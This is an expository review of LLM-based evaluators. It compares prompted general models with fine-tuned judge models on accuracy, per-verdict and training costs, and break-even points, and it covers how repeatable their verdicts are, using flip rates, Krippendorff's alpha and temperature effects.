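Prometheus 2 was the only general-purpose evaluator among them, and it beat Qwen only on personal information. It had been trained to score and to compare, but here it had to give yes-or-no verdicts without reference answers. Biskupski and Kleber suggest the change of format and the lack of reference answers as reasons for its poor result. Prometheus had the same change-of-format problem in 2024. The test therefore doesn't show how well Prometheus 2 judges in a format it was trained on.

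The choice of Qwen also complicates the comparison. Biskupski and Kleber tried 37 general models on parts of the same eight datasets and kept only one with 8 billion parameters or fewer, Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen was therefore selected for its performance on some of the test material, while the specialised models were not. It is a weak evaluator by wider standards. In the PRIMEAPE tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, it came tenth of twelve and gave a usable verdict only 73.2% of the time. The labels came from a single annotator, and some categories had as few as 34 items, so small differences between the models mean little.

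### A search for better prompts

A fairer test would give prompting as much care as developers give to training. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) did this by searching through 4,480 set-ups for pairwise judging, which combined 80 prompts, seven open-weight models, four randomness settings and a choice between judging each pair in one order or both. The models had between 7 and about 70 billion parameters, and none had been trained for evaluation.

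The search had three stages, and set-ups advanced based on both their agreement with people and their cost. All 4,480 set-ups judged 400 pairs from LMSys, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. The best 1,200 then judged 1,200 pairs, and the best 400 of those judged 3,548. Salinas and colleagues then tested the most accurate set-up of each size (small, medium and large) on new LMSys pairs and on PandaLM's own test set.

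| Agreement with human labels (%) | LMSys | PandaLM's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33 | 33 |
| Always the longer answer | 42 | 60 |
| PandaLM 7B | 38 | 62 |
| PandaLM 70B | – | 67 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 42 | – |
| Prompted, under 10 billion parameters | 45 | 67 |
| Prompted, medium | 47 | 78 |
| Prompted, large | 49 | 76 |

On PandaLM's own data, where a tuned evaluator should be strongest, the small prompted model equalled PandaLM 70B and the medium one beat it by 11 points. PandaLM 7B barely did better there than a rule of always choosing the longer answer. On LMSys, where the requests are longer and more complex than those in PandaLM's training data, PandaLM 7B did worse than that rule and JudgeLM 7B only matched it.

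The figures depend on the set-up. On the same test, Huang and colleagues measured 69.0% for PandaLM 7B and 75.8% for GPT-4, for which Salinas and colleagues give 67%. At 69.0%, PandaLM 7B would score slightly higher than the small prompted model but still lower than the other two.

The prompted models also benefited from labels, because the search used thousands of human preferences from LMSys to choose among the set-ups, without changing the models' weights. The LMSys test was therefore in-domain for them. They also did well on PandaLM's test, which was out-of-domain. The set-ups chosen on one dataset thus transferred to another, which is encouraging for prompting.

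In the search, the choice of model mattered most, followed closely by the form of the answer, and asking for a score from 0 to 10 for each response worked best. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results also helped. Asking the evaluator to explain its judgment, or to write its own answer first, made agreement worse, though Salinas and colleagues warn that this could change with models trained to reason. It is less clear how much the search itself contributed, because with one default prompt Qwen2.5 had already reached 45% on LMSys pairs at 7 billion parameters and 50% at 72 billion, about the same as the small and large winners of the search.

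PandaLM's base model was roughly two years older than the models in the search, so this comparison still can't isolate the effect of tuning. It does show that a tuned evaluator needs to be judged against the general models available at the time of use, rather than those its developers tested it against.

### Newer tuned models on unfamiliar answers

Evaluators built on newer base models can still lose accuracy outside their training data. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained evaluators from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The evaluators had to pick the correct answer to a mathematics problem from two answers written by the same model. Some training sets contained only answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. Others contained only answers from newer models, which solved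 42% to 50%.

Every evaluator trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, but that can't be the only cause, because nearly all the evaluators trained on strong answers were less accurate on weak ones, which should have been easier. Retraining on the newer answers also helped in every case, by up to 7.6 points for the largest model.

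Evaluators were usually more accurate on new answers to questions from the training set than on answers to new questions, and the largest model had the biggest gap. Part of an evaluator's apparent accuracy may therefore come from familiarity with particular questions, which doesn't help with new ones. Singh and colleagues found similar patterns on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. But they compared only tuned evaluators, so the results don't show whether the same models would have done better with a prompt alone.

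### The same model, prompted and tuned

To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers have to give the same test to a base model and a tuned copy of it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have done this, at least in part.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used four recent models and about 50,000 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. It trained on three-quarters of the pairs from each source and tested on the rest.

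| Accuracy (%) | Untuned | Tuned on 256 pairs per source | Tuned on all training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 75.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 68.5 |

Tuning on all the training pairs helped every model, so it works on current models too, given enough examples. The tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen beat the untuned 27-billion-parameter one. Tuning on 256 pairs per source did little and made two models slightly worse. With the same number of labels, Cao and colleagues got a larger gain in accuracy, between 1.7 and 4.1 points. They left the model unchanged and learned only how much weight to give its separate judgements on qualities such as clarity and correctness.

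All the test pairs came from the training sources, so these are in-domain gains. Preferences also differed by source, with longer answers tending to win in one and lose in another. A tuned model can learn which preference belongs to which source, which would raise its score on these pairs without helping on a source outside the seventeen.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing evaluators on new criteria. Their PointRubric dataset has 1,042 questions, each with its own six criteria and four responses, and the evaluator decides whether a response meets a criterion. They kept whole questions out of training, so they tested the tuned models on rubrics for unseen questions. They read each model's verdict both from the text it wrote and from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No".

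| Accuracy on PointRubric (%) | Untuned, written | Tuned, written | Untuned, probabilities | Tuned, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 37.0 | 56.0 | 58.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.8 | 90.2 | 76.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 80.8 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 89.5 |

Tuning greatly improved the written verdicts of the 1.7-billion-parameter model and worsened those of the largest, but it made almost no difference to the two larger models when they were assessed by their probabilities. Much of the small models' gain therefore seems to have come from learning to state a verdict in the right form. The untuned models already held more of the relevant information than their written answers suggested.

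Xie and colleagues confirmed this with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations without changing the model. On the untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model, a probe reached 87.5%, compared with 51.8% for the written verdicts. Tuning the model first improved the probe only at the smallest size. A probe still has to learn from labelled examples, but this takes much less training than changing the model's weights.

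On a second dataset, of science questions, tuning improved the written verdicts at every model size, and the 8-billion-parameter model's macro-F1 rose from 0.609 to 0.642. Reading the untuned model's probabilities instead of its written verdicts raised macro-F1 to 0.756, a much larger gain.

The tuned models may have been at a disadvantage because they were trained to judge all of a rubric's criteria together but tested on one criterion at a time. The labels are another weakness because they came from GPT-4o, although people who checked 100 of the responses agreed with about 91% of its verdicts, weighted by importance. The individual test criteria were new, but they came from the same source as the training criteria and shared their style and six-part structure.

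Comparisons with base models on other measures are just as uneven. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) examines whether evaluators contradict themselves, and includes two tuned from Qwen2.5-3B, M-Prometheus and JudgeLRM. On its main measure of unstable verdicts, where lower is better, the base model scored 0.530, M-Prometheus 0.245 and JudgeLRM 0.515. JudgeLRM was more consistent than the base model on mathematics and less consistent on factual questions. These figures don't show which of the three is the best judge, because an evaluator can be consistent but wrong.

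Praetor's developers also compared it with its base model on benchmarks outside their own data, and the gain was smaller on some of them. This is probably the best available estimate of how much a general-purpose tuned evaluator gains on unfamiliar work, but it comes from one 2024 base model and from the team that built the evaluator.

No study published by late 2026 seems to have fully compared tuned and untuned versions of the same model outside the tuned version's training data. Such a study would tune a copy of a current open-weight model on many tasks, formats and rubrics, then test both versions on tasks and criteria absent from that training. If the training covered only summaries, code and chat, for example, the test could use refusal letters. The test text would come from models newer than those in the training set, and several people would label each item independently. Both versions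 would get the same rubric and the same opportunity to reason. The researchers would read the untuned model's probabilities as well as its written answers, so that answering in the wrong format didn't by itself lower its score.

If the tuned copy kept most of its in-domain lead on new data, training would have improved its judging in ways that carry over to new work. If the lead vanished, training would mainly have fitted the model to particular labellers and datasets. If the tuned copy did worse than the original, that would support Huang and colleagues' claim that tuning itself narrows the range of tasks a model can judge well.

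## What each approach costs at comparable accuracy

A prompted evaluator costs almost nothing to set up, while a tuned evaluator has an upfront training cost but usually costs less per verdict. If the two are about equally accurate on the task, which is cheaper depends on how many verdicts the user needs. It also depends on how the user writes the requests, which can change the cost severalfold.

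### The price of a prompted verdict

Providers charge by the token, with a higher price for output than for input. Suppose an insurer wants to check a 1,000-token letter on five criteria, using 300 tokens of general instructions and 100 tokens to describe each criterion. With separate calls, the model reads the letter and the instructions five times. For $n$ criteria of $c$ tokens each, a text of $T$ tokens and instructions of $I$ tokens, the input is

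$$\text{separate calls: } n(T + I + c) \qquad\qquad \text{joint call: } T + I + nc$$

so the insurer pays for 7,000 input tokens with separate calls and 1,800 with a joint call.

The bill falls by less than this because the model writes something about every criterion, whether the calls are separate or joint. Often most of the output is reasoning, which users pay for but may never see. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, it wrote about 660 tokens per criterion in separate calls, of which about 600 were reasoning, and about 470 per criterion in joint calls. Google charged $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. At those rates, one letter would cost the following.

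| | Separate calls | Joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 7,000 tokens, $0.0053 | 1,800 tokens, $0.0014 |
| Output | 3,300 tokens, $0.0124 | 2,350 tokens, $0.0088 |
| Total | $0.0176 | $0.0102 |

The joint call cuts the input by 74% but the bill by only 42%. Switching to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna would save more, because it has lower prices and produces much less output. The same letter would cost about $0.0024 with separate calls and $0.0010 with a joint call.

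*Prompt caching* can reduce the cost of separate calls, because the provider charges less for the opening of a request if it has recently processed the same opening. For Luna, OpenAI charges $0.02 per million tokens for a cached opening instead of the usual $0.20. However, it charges $0.25 per million for tokens it adds to the cache. If each request contains the instructions, then the criterion, then the letter, the five requests share only the 300 tokens of instructions. The surcharge on the other tokens cancels the saving, and the input still costs $0.0014. If the letter comes before the criterion, four of the five requests can reuse the cached letter as well, and the input costs about $0.0005.

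The software that Rao and Callison-Burch used puts the criterion before the text, so Luna's users would pay full price for almost every text. Caching still reduced the cost of separate calls to Luna from $3.45 to $1.84 in their tests, because the fixed instructions were more than 1,600 tokens long.

### Two decision models and three cheap general models

These figures come from the most detailed cost comparison so far, by Rao and Callison-Burch. They used 1,021 human-labeled texts from seven benchmarks, which gave 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. The prompted evaluators were Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which their makers market as fast and inexpensive. Each model ran with a standard prompt, default reasoning settings and no graded examples.

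The decision models, Jev and the Decider, received the same criteria, always together in one call. Their owners charged only for input tokens, at $0.042 per million for Jev and $0.02 per million for the Decider. The table shows how often each evaluator matched the human label when the prompted evaluators used separate calls. The first two datasets have yes-or-no criteria and the others have ordered levels.

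| Accuracy (%) | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| Health advice | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Learner essays | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| Single dialogue turns | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| Whole dialogues | 48.6 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
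| Answers to readers' questions | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 |
| Dialogue replies using a given fact | 62.0 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 |
| Dialogue replies in a given persona | 56.4 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 |

Each decision model had 27 comparisons, one for each combination of three prompted evaluators and nine datasets. The Decider was significantly more accurate than the prompted evaluator in 8 and significantly less accurate in 5. For Jev, both counts were 4.

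In five of the Decider's other 14 comparisons, the data were good enough to put the difference in accuracy within 5 points. In the other nine, the samples were too small to show either a difference or a near tie. The set of whole dialogues, for example, had only 25 texts.

All eight of the Decider's leads come from three datasets, and the results on two of those datasets need careful interpretation. The Decider's training data included HelpSteer2 labels for the same four qualities that the test covered, and the published description doesn't say whether the test replies were among them. Even with this possible advantage, the Decider was not significantly more accurate on HelpSteer2 than the fixed rule that gives the same answers without reading the replies. Excluding HelpSteer2 leaves the Decider with five leads and five deficits.

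The other three-way lead is on the learner essays. In the human labels, 36% of the essay scores are in the top two levels, but no prompted evaluator gave such scores more than 4.2% of the time. An insurer with a similar problem and some labelled letters might correct much of it by raising the scores or adding examples to the prompt. The study tested the models without such help, so it addresses whether a decision model can replace an evaluator without further preparation, but not how well a carefully prepared prompt would do.

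The evaluators differed much more clearly in cost than in accuracy. The Decider gave all 5,003 verdicts for $0.058 and Jev for $0.063. The next table shows what the prompted evaluators cost in four set-ups, with multiples of the Decider's cost in brackets. The last two columns count the comparisons in which each decision model was significantly ahead and behind.

| Prompted evaluators | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | Decider ahead / behind | Jev ahead / behind |
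|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | $1.84 (32×) | $20.59 (357×) | $4.18 (73×) | 8 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| Joint calls | $1.01 (18×) | $11.52 (200×) | $3.40 (59×) | 8 / 6 | 4 / 3 |
| Separate calls, high reasoning effort | $2.30 (40×) | $42.77 (742×) | $5.90 (102×) | 7 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Separate calls, higher-priced models | $14.73 (255×) | $62.30 (1,080×) | $4.27 (74×) | 7 / 6 | 2 / 4 |

Joint calls reduced the number of requests from 5,003 to 1,021 but cut costs by only 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's saving was smaller partly because Rao and Callison-Burch reached the model through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies, and the joint calls went to a more expensive mix of hosts. At DeepSeek's own list prices, joint calls would have saved 36%.

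The decision models were also faster. With separate calls, Luna took 859 seconds, Gemini 950 and DeepSeek 6,298, while the Decider took 149 and Jev 29. The Decider could have been faster, because Perplexity's limit of ten requests per second accounted for most of its time. On most datasets, the prompted evaluators also had the advantage of processing 16 to 32 requests at once, while the decision models could process only 8. In the joint calls, where all of them processed 8 at once, the prompted evaluators took 5 to 68 times as long as the Decider. The difference matters little for a weekly report, but it matters more for a chatbot that checks each reply before sending it, because users have to wait for the check to finish.

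### Paying for more reasoning or a better model

Neither more reasoning nor a more expensive model reliably improved accuracy. High reasoning effort doubled Gemini's cost, but no prompted evaluator's overall accuracy changed by more than half a point. In the last row of the table, Rao and Callison-Burch replaced the three cheap models with GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Terra was 2.1 points more accurate than Luna and cost eight times as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3.4 points more accurate than the cheaper DeepSeek model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.8 points less accurate than the cheaper Gemini model. Without the learner essays, Terra's gain shrinks to 0.5 points and DeepSeek's to 1.5.

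These higher-priced models are a weak test of whether paying more improves results. Google's and DeepSeek's were older than the cheap models they replaced, and the study didn't include any company's most capable model. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost only $4.27 because OpenRouter sent most of its requests to one inexpensive host. At DeepSeek's list prices, the same work would have cost $11.05.

A more expensive evaluator is most useful if it avoids the cheap one's errors, but in this study it seldom did. The more expensive models repeated 79.8% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with 86.5% for the cheap models. For Jev's most confident errors, the shares were 94.8% and 96.0%.

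However, many of these "errors" are disputable. Six of the datasets behind the Decider's figure had several human raters per text, and the raters disagreed on 67 of the 72 confident errors from those datasets. In some of these cases, five evaluators that agree on a "wrong" answer may be right, or at least no more wrong than the label.

Shared errors also limit what a user gains from a *cascade*, in which a cheap evaluator answers first and passes its uncertain cases to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades from their recorded verdicts, with the Decider first and a cheap prompted evaluator second. The gain in accuracy over the best single evaluator was at most 1.7 points, even when they chose the confidence threshold on the test data, and at most 1.2 points when they chose it on separate data. On six of the nine datasets, a cascade matched the best prompted evaluator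 at less than half the cost, though on three of those the Decider alone was already more accurate.

The overlap in errors may be smaller when the second evaluator is much stronger. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6's advantage over Jev came only from cases where Jev's confidence was low. Jev gave 96 wrong verdicts with a confidence below 0.6, and GPT-6 judged 63 of those cases correctly.

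### Where the saving comes from

The Decider's low cost has at least three causes, only one of which has much to do with training. First, Perplexity charges less per token than the owners of the general models do. Luna's input price is ten times the Decider's and Gemini's is about 37 times, so both would cost more even if they generated no output. Second, the Decider generates no output, while output made up 60% of Gemini's bill for separate calls. Third, training allows a fairly small model to do the task.

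A list price may differ from what the evaluator costs to run. Perplexity's launch announcement gave $0.04 per million tokens, twice the price in the rest of its documentation. At that price, all the multiples in the table would halve, and the range for separate calls would become 16 to 178.

Running a similar model privately can cost far more. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators that PayPal built to sort records of programmers' sessions with AI coding assistants. PayPal's 27-billion-parameter decision model, the same size as the Decider, cost $0.62 in computing per 1,000 sessions. Even if each session and its questions came to 1,000 tokens, Perplexity would charge $0.02 for 1,000 sessions. PayPal's figure comes from processing one request at a time, and batching would lower it. Nobody outside Perplexity can tell whether batching explains the whole gap or Perplexity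 also sells at a loss to attract customers.

A developer can also save money without training a model, by reading an untrained model's probabilities for the permitted answers instead of having it write a verdict, as Xie and colleagues did. On the 111 hardest public questions of JevBench, a benchmark for decision models, Weng and colleagues list an untrained 27-billion-parameter model at 75.7% and Jev at 73.0%. Their own tuned 35-billion-parameter model reached 79.3%, but its lead over the untrained model was not significant. An insurer could therefore get much of the saving from an open-weight model and a well-designed request, without collecting training data.

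How much accuracy is lost by skipping written reasoning depends on the task. On the JevBench questions, Luna scored 96.4%, the same as a DeepSeek model that did write text. Subramanian found a gap on JudgeBench, where the best of 14 decision models reached 84.6%, about level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning (84.4%) but below GPT-5.6 (93.1%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (94.7%) with reasoning. Decision models are thus a cheap replacement for a general model that answers without reasoning, but they are less accurate than one that reasons on questions with a single correct answer.

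Reasoning is also slow. Qwen3.5-4B beat Kev-4B on JudgeBench by reasoning, but it took a median of 117 seconds per judgement on a laptop GPU, compared with 0.70 seconds for Kev-4B.

Sometimes a user can pay for reasoning once per prompt and reuse it to judge every candidate response. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer for each prompt, and Jev then checked 16 candidate responses against it. On prompts with a single correct answer, this method picked a correct response 90.8% of the time and cost $0.0051 per prompt. Having GPT-5.6 reason about all 16 responses gave 91.2% for $0.0827, and Opus gave 94.6% for $0.1308.

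The 16-fold saving over GPT-5.6 depends on spreading the cost of the reference answer over many responses. With one response per prompt, the reference would make up most of the cost. A reference answer also requires a question with a definite answer, so it would help in grading a mathematics problem but not the tone of a refusal letter. Subramanian also had to assume which version of GPT-5.6 the provider had supplied, and therefore its price.

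### What it costs to build and run an evaluator

Computing is often the smallest part of the cost of training. PayPal trained its 4-billion-parameter evaluator in 41.6 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and its 27-billion-parameter evaluator in 89.5 minutes on three. At $1.25 per processor-hour, the rate Weng and colleagues use for their running costs, this training would cost about $0.87 and $5.59. These figures leave out earlier rounds of training, and the method trained less than 1% of each model's parameters.

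Evaluators trained to reason cost more. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) itemises the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter evaluator that can use tools while it reasons. Excluding salaries, training it on a teacher model's examples cost about $340, including $130 for the teacher, and training it by reinforcement learning without a teacher cost about $690.

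Human labels can cost far more than computing. At two minutes per verdict and $30 an hour, 5,000 verdicts would cost $5,000. PayPal took its labels from a frontier model at about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions, so labelling the 1,818 training records would have cost about $11. The saving comes with a loss of accuracy. On 200 held-out sessions, the two tuned evaluators agreed with the frontier model's labels 83% to 85% of the time on whether a session was about coding, but only 68% to 70% on which of eight kinds of work it contained. The frontier model was not entirely consistent either, changing at least one yes-or-no answer on 15 of the 177 sessions it labelled twice.

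The labels also go out of date. PayPal's older labels came from a mix of models and prompts. When Weng and colleagues had two frontier models relabel 500 sessions, the models agreed with each other on 376, but matched the stored label on only 101 of those. A company whose categories or standards change that much has to pay for new labels and new training each time.

Hosting the finished model also costs money. Salinas and colleagues estimated their cost per token by timing a large batch of judgements and dividing the hardware's rental price by the number of tokens processed, which is accurate only if the hardware stays busy. PayPal's 4-billion-parameter evaluator needs about three minutes to judge 1,000 sessions, or $0.06 of computing. If a company rents the processor all day for those 1,000 sessions, it pays $30, or $0.03 per session. The frontier model would have cost $0.0063 per session,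 so at that rent the small evaluator is cheaper only above about 4,800 sessions a day. Renting by the minute or sharing the processor with other work avoids paying for idle time.

A smaller or privately hosted model isn't always cheaper. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators of very long videos, gives the cost of judging the same 630 pairs with different models. A general Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters cost $15.50 on rented hardware, while Google's hosted Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cost $9.11. The smallest Gemma model took twice as much processor time as the next size up.

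Both approaches need human labels for testing, and the labels can cost more than the models. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of how well LLM evaluators agree with people, required about 75 hours of human annotation, 200 hours of processor time and $125 in fees to OpenAI. At $30 an hour, the annotation would have cost about $2,250.

Small tests save money but may not show which evaluator is more accurate. For an evaluator with 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points with 200 labelled verdicts and about 2.5 with 1,000. Weng and colleagues' larger evaluator cost ten times as much to run as their smaller one, but they could not tell from 200 sessions whether it was better. They treat the smaller one as a reasonable default but note that the test didn't show the two to be equally accurate.

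### When training pays for itself

If training and setting up an evaluator costs $F$, a prompted verdict costs $p$ and a tuned verdict costs $t$, the tuned evaluator pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{p - t}$$

verdicts. Testing costs drop out if both evaluators need the same test. Suppose the fixed cost is $2,000 and a tuned verdict costs $0.0001. That running cost lies between those of PayPal's two evaluators, which come to about $0.00002 and $0.0002 per answer on a busy processor.

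In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, each verdict from a separate call cost about $0.004 with Gemini and $0.0004 with Luna. The tuned evaluator would break even after about 513,000 verdicts against Gemini and 6.7 million against Luna. Joint calls halve Luna's cost per verdict to about $0.0002, which raises its break-even point to 20 million verdicts. The next table adds the two documented training costs and a larger budget that would cover human labels and some staff time.

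| Fixed cost | Prompted verdict at $0.004 | At $0.0004 | At $0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $340, trained on a teacher's examples | 87,000 | 1.1 million | 3.4 million |
| $690, reinforcement learning | 177,000 | 2.3 million | 6.9 million |
| $2,000, illustrative | 513,000 | 6.7 million | 20 million |
| $10,000, with human labels and staff time | 2.6 million | 33 million | 100 million |

The first two rows are probably optimistic, because the evaluator they describe writes out its reasoning and would cost more than $0.0001 per verdict to run. At $0.0004 per verdict, it would never pay for itself compared with Luna.

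The price of the prompted evaluator matters as much as the cost of training. Cutting that price tenfold, from $0.004 to $0.0004, raises the break-even point 13-fold. Many arguments for tuning were made when the alternative was GPT-4, and they are weaker now that cheap general models exist.

Retraining shortens the time a company has to recover the cost of each version. A company that spends $2,000 on a new version every six months would need about 37,000 verdicts a day to break even against Luna's separate calls.

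PayPal's case shows how much staff time can change the result. Its smaller evaluator saves about $6.24 per 1,000 sessions compared with the frontier model. The final training run and the labels cost about $12 in all, which those savings would recover after roughly 2,000 sessions. If building the evaluator also took one week of an engineer's time, at an assumed $5,000, breaking even would take about 800,000 sessions, or more than five passes through the 148,000 records that Weng and colleagues had. They also built it because the company didn't want its source code to leave its own systems.

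Someone who rents a decision model that another company has already trained has no training cost to recover, so they save money from the first verdict, provided that the model is accurate enough. For the insurer, checking a million letters on five criteria means five million verdicts. At the average costs in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, with separate calls for the prompted evaluators, these would cost about $21,000 with Gemini, $1,800 with Luna and $58 with the Decider. The saving over Gemini would easily pay for a thorough test on human-labelled letters, but the saving over Luna is less than the $2,250 that 75 hours of annotation would cost.

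## Whether the same text gets the same score twice

An insurer that rejects every letter scored below 4 needs to know that a letter scored 4 today would score 4 again tomorrow. *Repeatability* means that an evaluator gives the same verdict when it receives the same request again. The insurer would also want the score to stay the same when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. And if the evaluator scores letter A above letter B, it should choose A when it compares the two. LLM evaluators are inconsistent in all three ways, mostly with texts of similar quality. Training seems to reduce some of these inconsistencies, but few researchers have tested this.

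### Measuring repeatability

The *flip rate* is the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one. If an evaluator compares the same two texts $N$ times, and $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count its answers, then

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Suppose an evaluator compares summaries B and C of the palace story ten times. The verdict is C seven times, B twice and a tie once, so the flip rate is 30%. The chance that two new requests would give different verdicts is higher, at 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 46%.

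*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for chance, as kappa does, but it also works for more than two runs and for ordered scores:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between runs on the same text, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between verdicts drawn at random from the whole set. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8.

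Suppose an evaluator checks 100 summaries for consistency twice. It labels 55 consistent both times and 35 inconsistent both times, and its verdicts differ on the other 10, so $D_o$ is 0.10. Of all 200 verdicts, 60% are "consistent", so two verdicts picked at random differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10/0.48 = 0.79.

Now suppose both runs label 90 summaries "consistent" and differ on the other 10. The runs agree as often as before, but 95% of the verdicts are now "consistent", so $D_e$ drops to 0.095 and alpha to −0.05. A low alpha can therefore mean that an evaluator often gives the same text different verdicts, or that it gives almost every text the same verdict.

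### Sending the same request again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight evaluators three times each with the same prompts and settings. The tasks included deciding whether news summaries were consistent with their articles, and choosing between two chatbots' conversations from MT-Bench or calling a tie. The accuracy figures in the table are for the summary task and are balanced, which means they average the evaluator's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

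| | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, summaries | 0.326 | 0.628 | 0.788 |
| Alpha, MT-Bench | 0.265 | 0.507 | 0.563 |
| Accuracy, average single run (%) | 59.1 | 69.8 | 79.4 |
| Accuracy, majority of three runs (%) | 61.4 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| Accuracy, random sampling off (%) | 58.4 | 69.3 | 79.2 |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Its agreement across runs was only slightly higher than the agreement among different people judging the same conversations, which had an alpha of 0.478.

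Repeatability also depended on the criterion. On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly steady on coherence and consistency but had very low alphas on fluency. If the models gave nearly every summary the same fluency score, alpha would be low even though few scores changed, as in the second example above.

A model's average accuracy can remain stable across runs even when its individual verdicts change. Qwen3's accuracy on the summaries had a standard deviation of only 0.32 percentage points between runs, because new errors replaced those that disappeared. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), models checked long professional reports against criteria written by experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. GPT-4.1's overall agreement with the human labels differed by no more than 0.2% over three runs. An insurer comparing two letter-writing systems can probably tolerate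 some flipped verdicts if it tests enough letters, but they are a bigger concern if it uses the verdicts to reject individual letters.

Three runs give little information about any single text. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. Their average flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9% respectively, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Each model had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions, while GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight others and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten. The highest flip rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question. A rate above 50% is possible because the models could also call a tie.

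These pairs were a hard test because Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, and the evaluators' scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the responses between trials, so an evaluator's preference for a position may have caused some of the flips.

Repeating a request and taking the majority verdict helps, but the gains shrink quickly. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs about 87% of the time. It took about 3 runs to reach 90% agreement and 11 to reach 95%. On questions with a flip rate of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 runs. Running a cheap prompted evaluator 11 times per verdict makes it much more expensive, so a sensible user would repeat only the close cases.

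### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Most of this variation comes from the way a language model writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called *temperature*, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If a token has probability $p_i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

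$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, an evaluator answers "pass" with a probability of 60% and "fail" with 40%. At a temperature of 0.6, the setting Haldar and Hockenmaier used, the probability of "pass" is 66%. At 0.2 it is 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. By convention, a temperature of zero means the software always picks the most likely token.

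Even at temperature zero, the same request often gets different answers, although in principle it should always get the same one. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times each at this setting, the average flip rate dropped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, and its verdicts split evenly on one of them. The true reductions may be a little smaller, because with only ten trials the most common verdict tends to look more dominant than it is.

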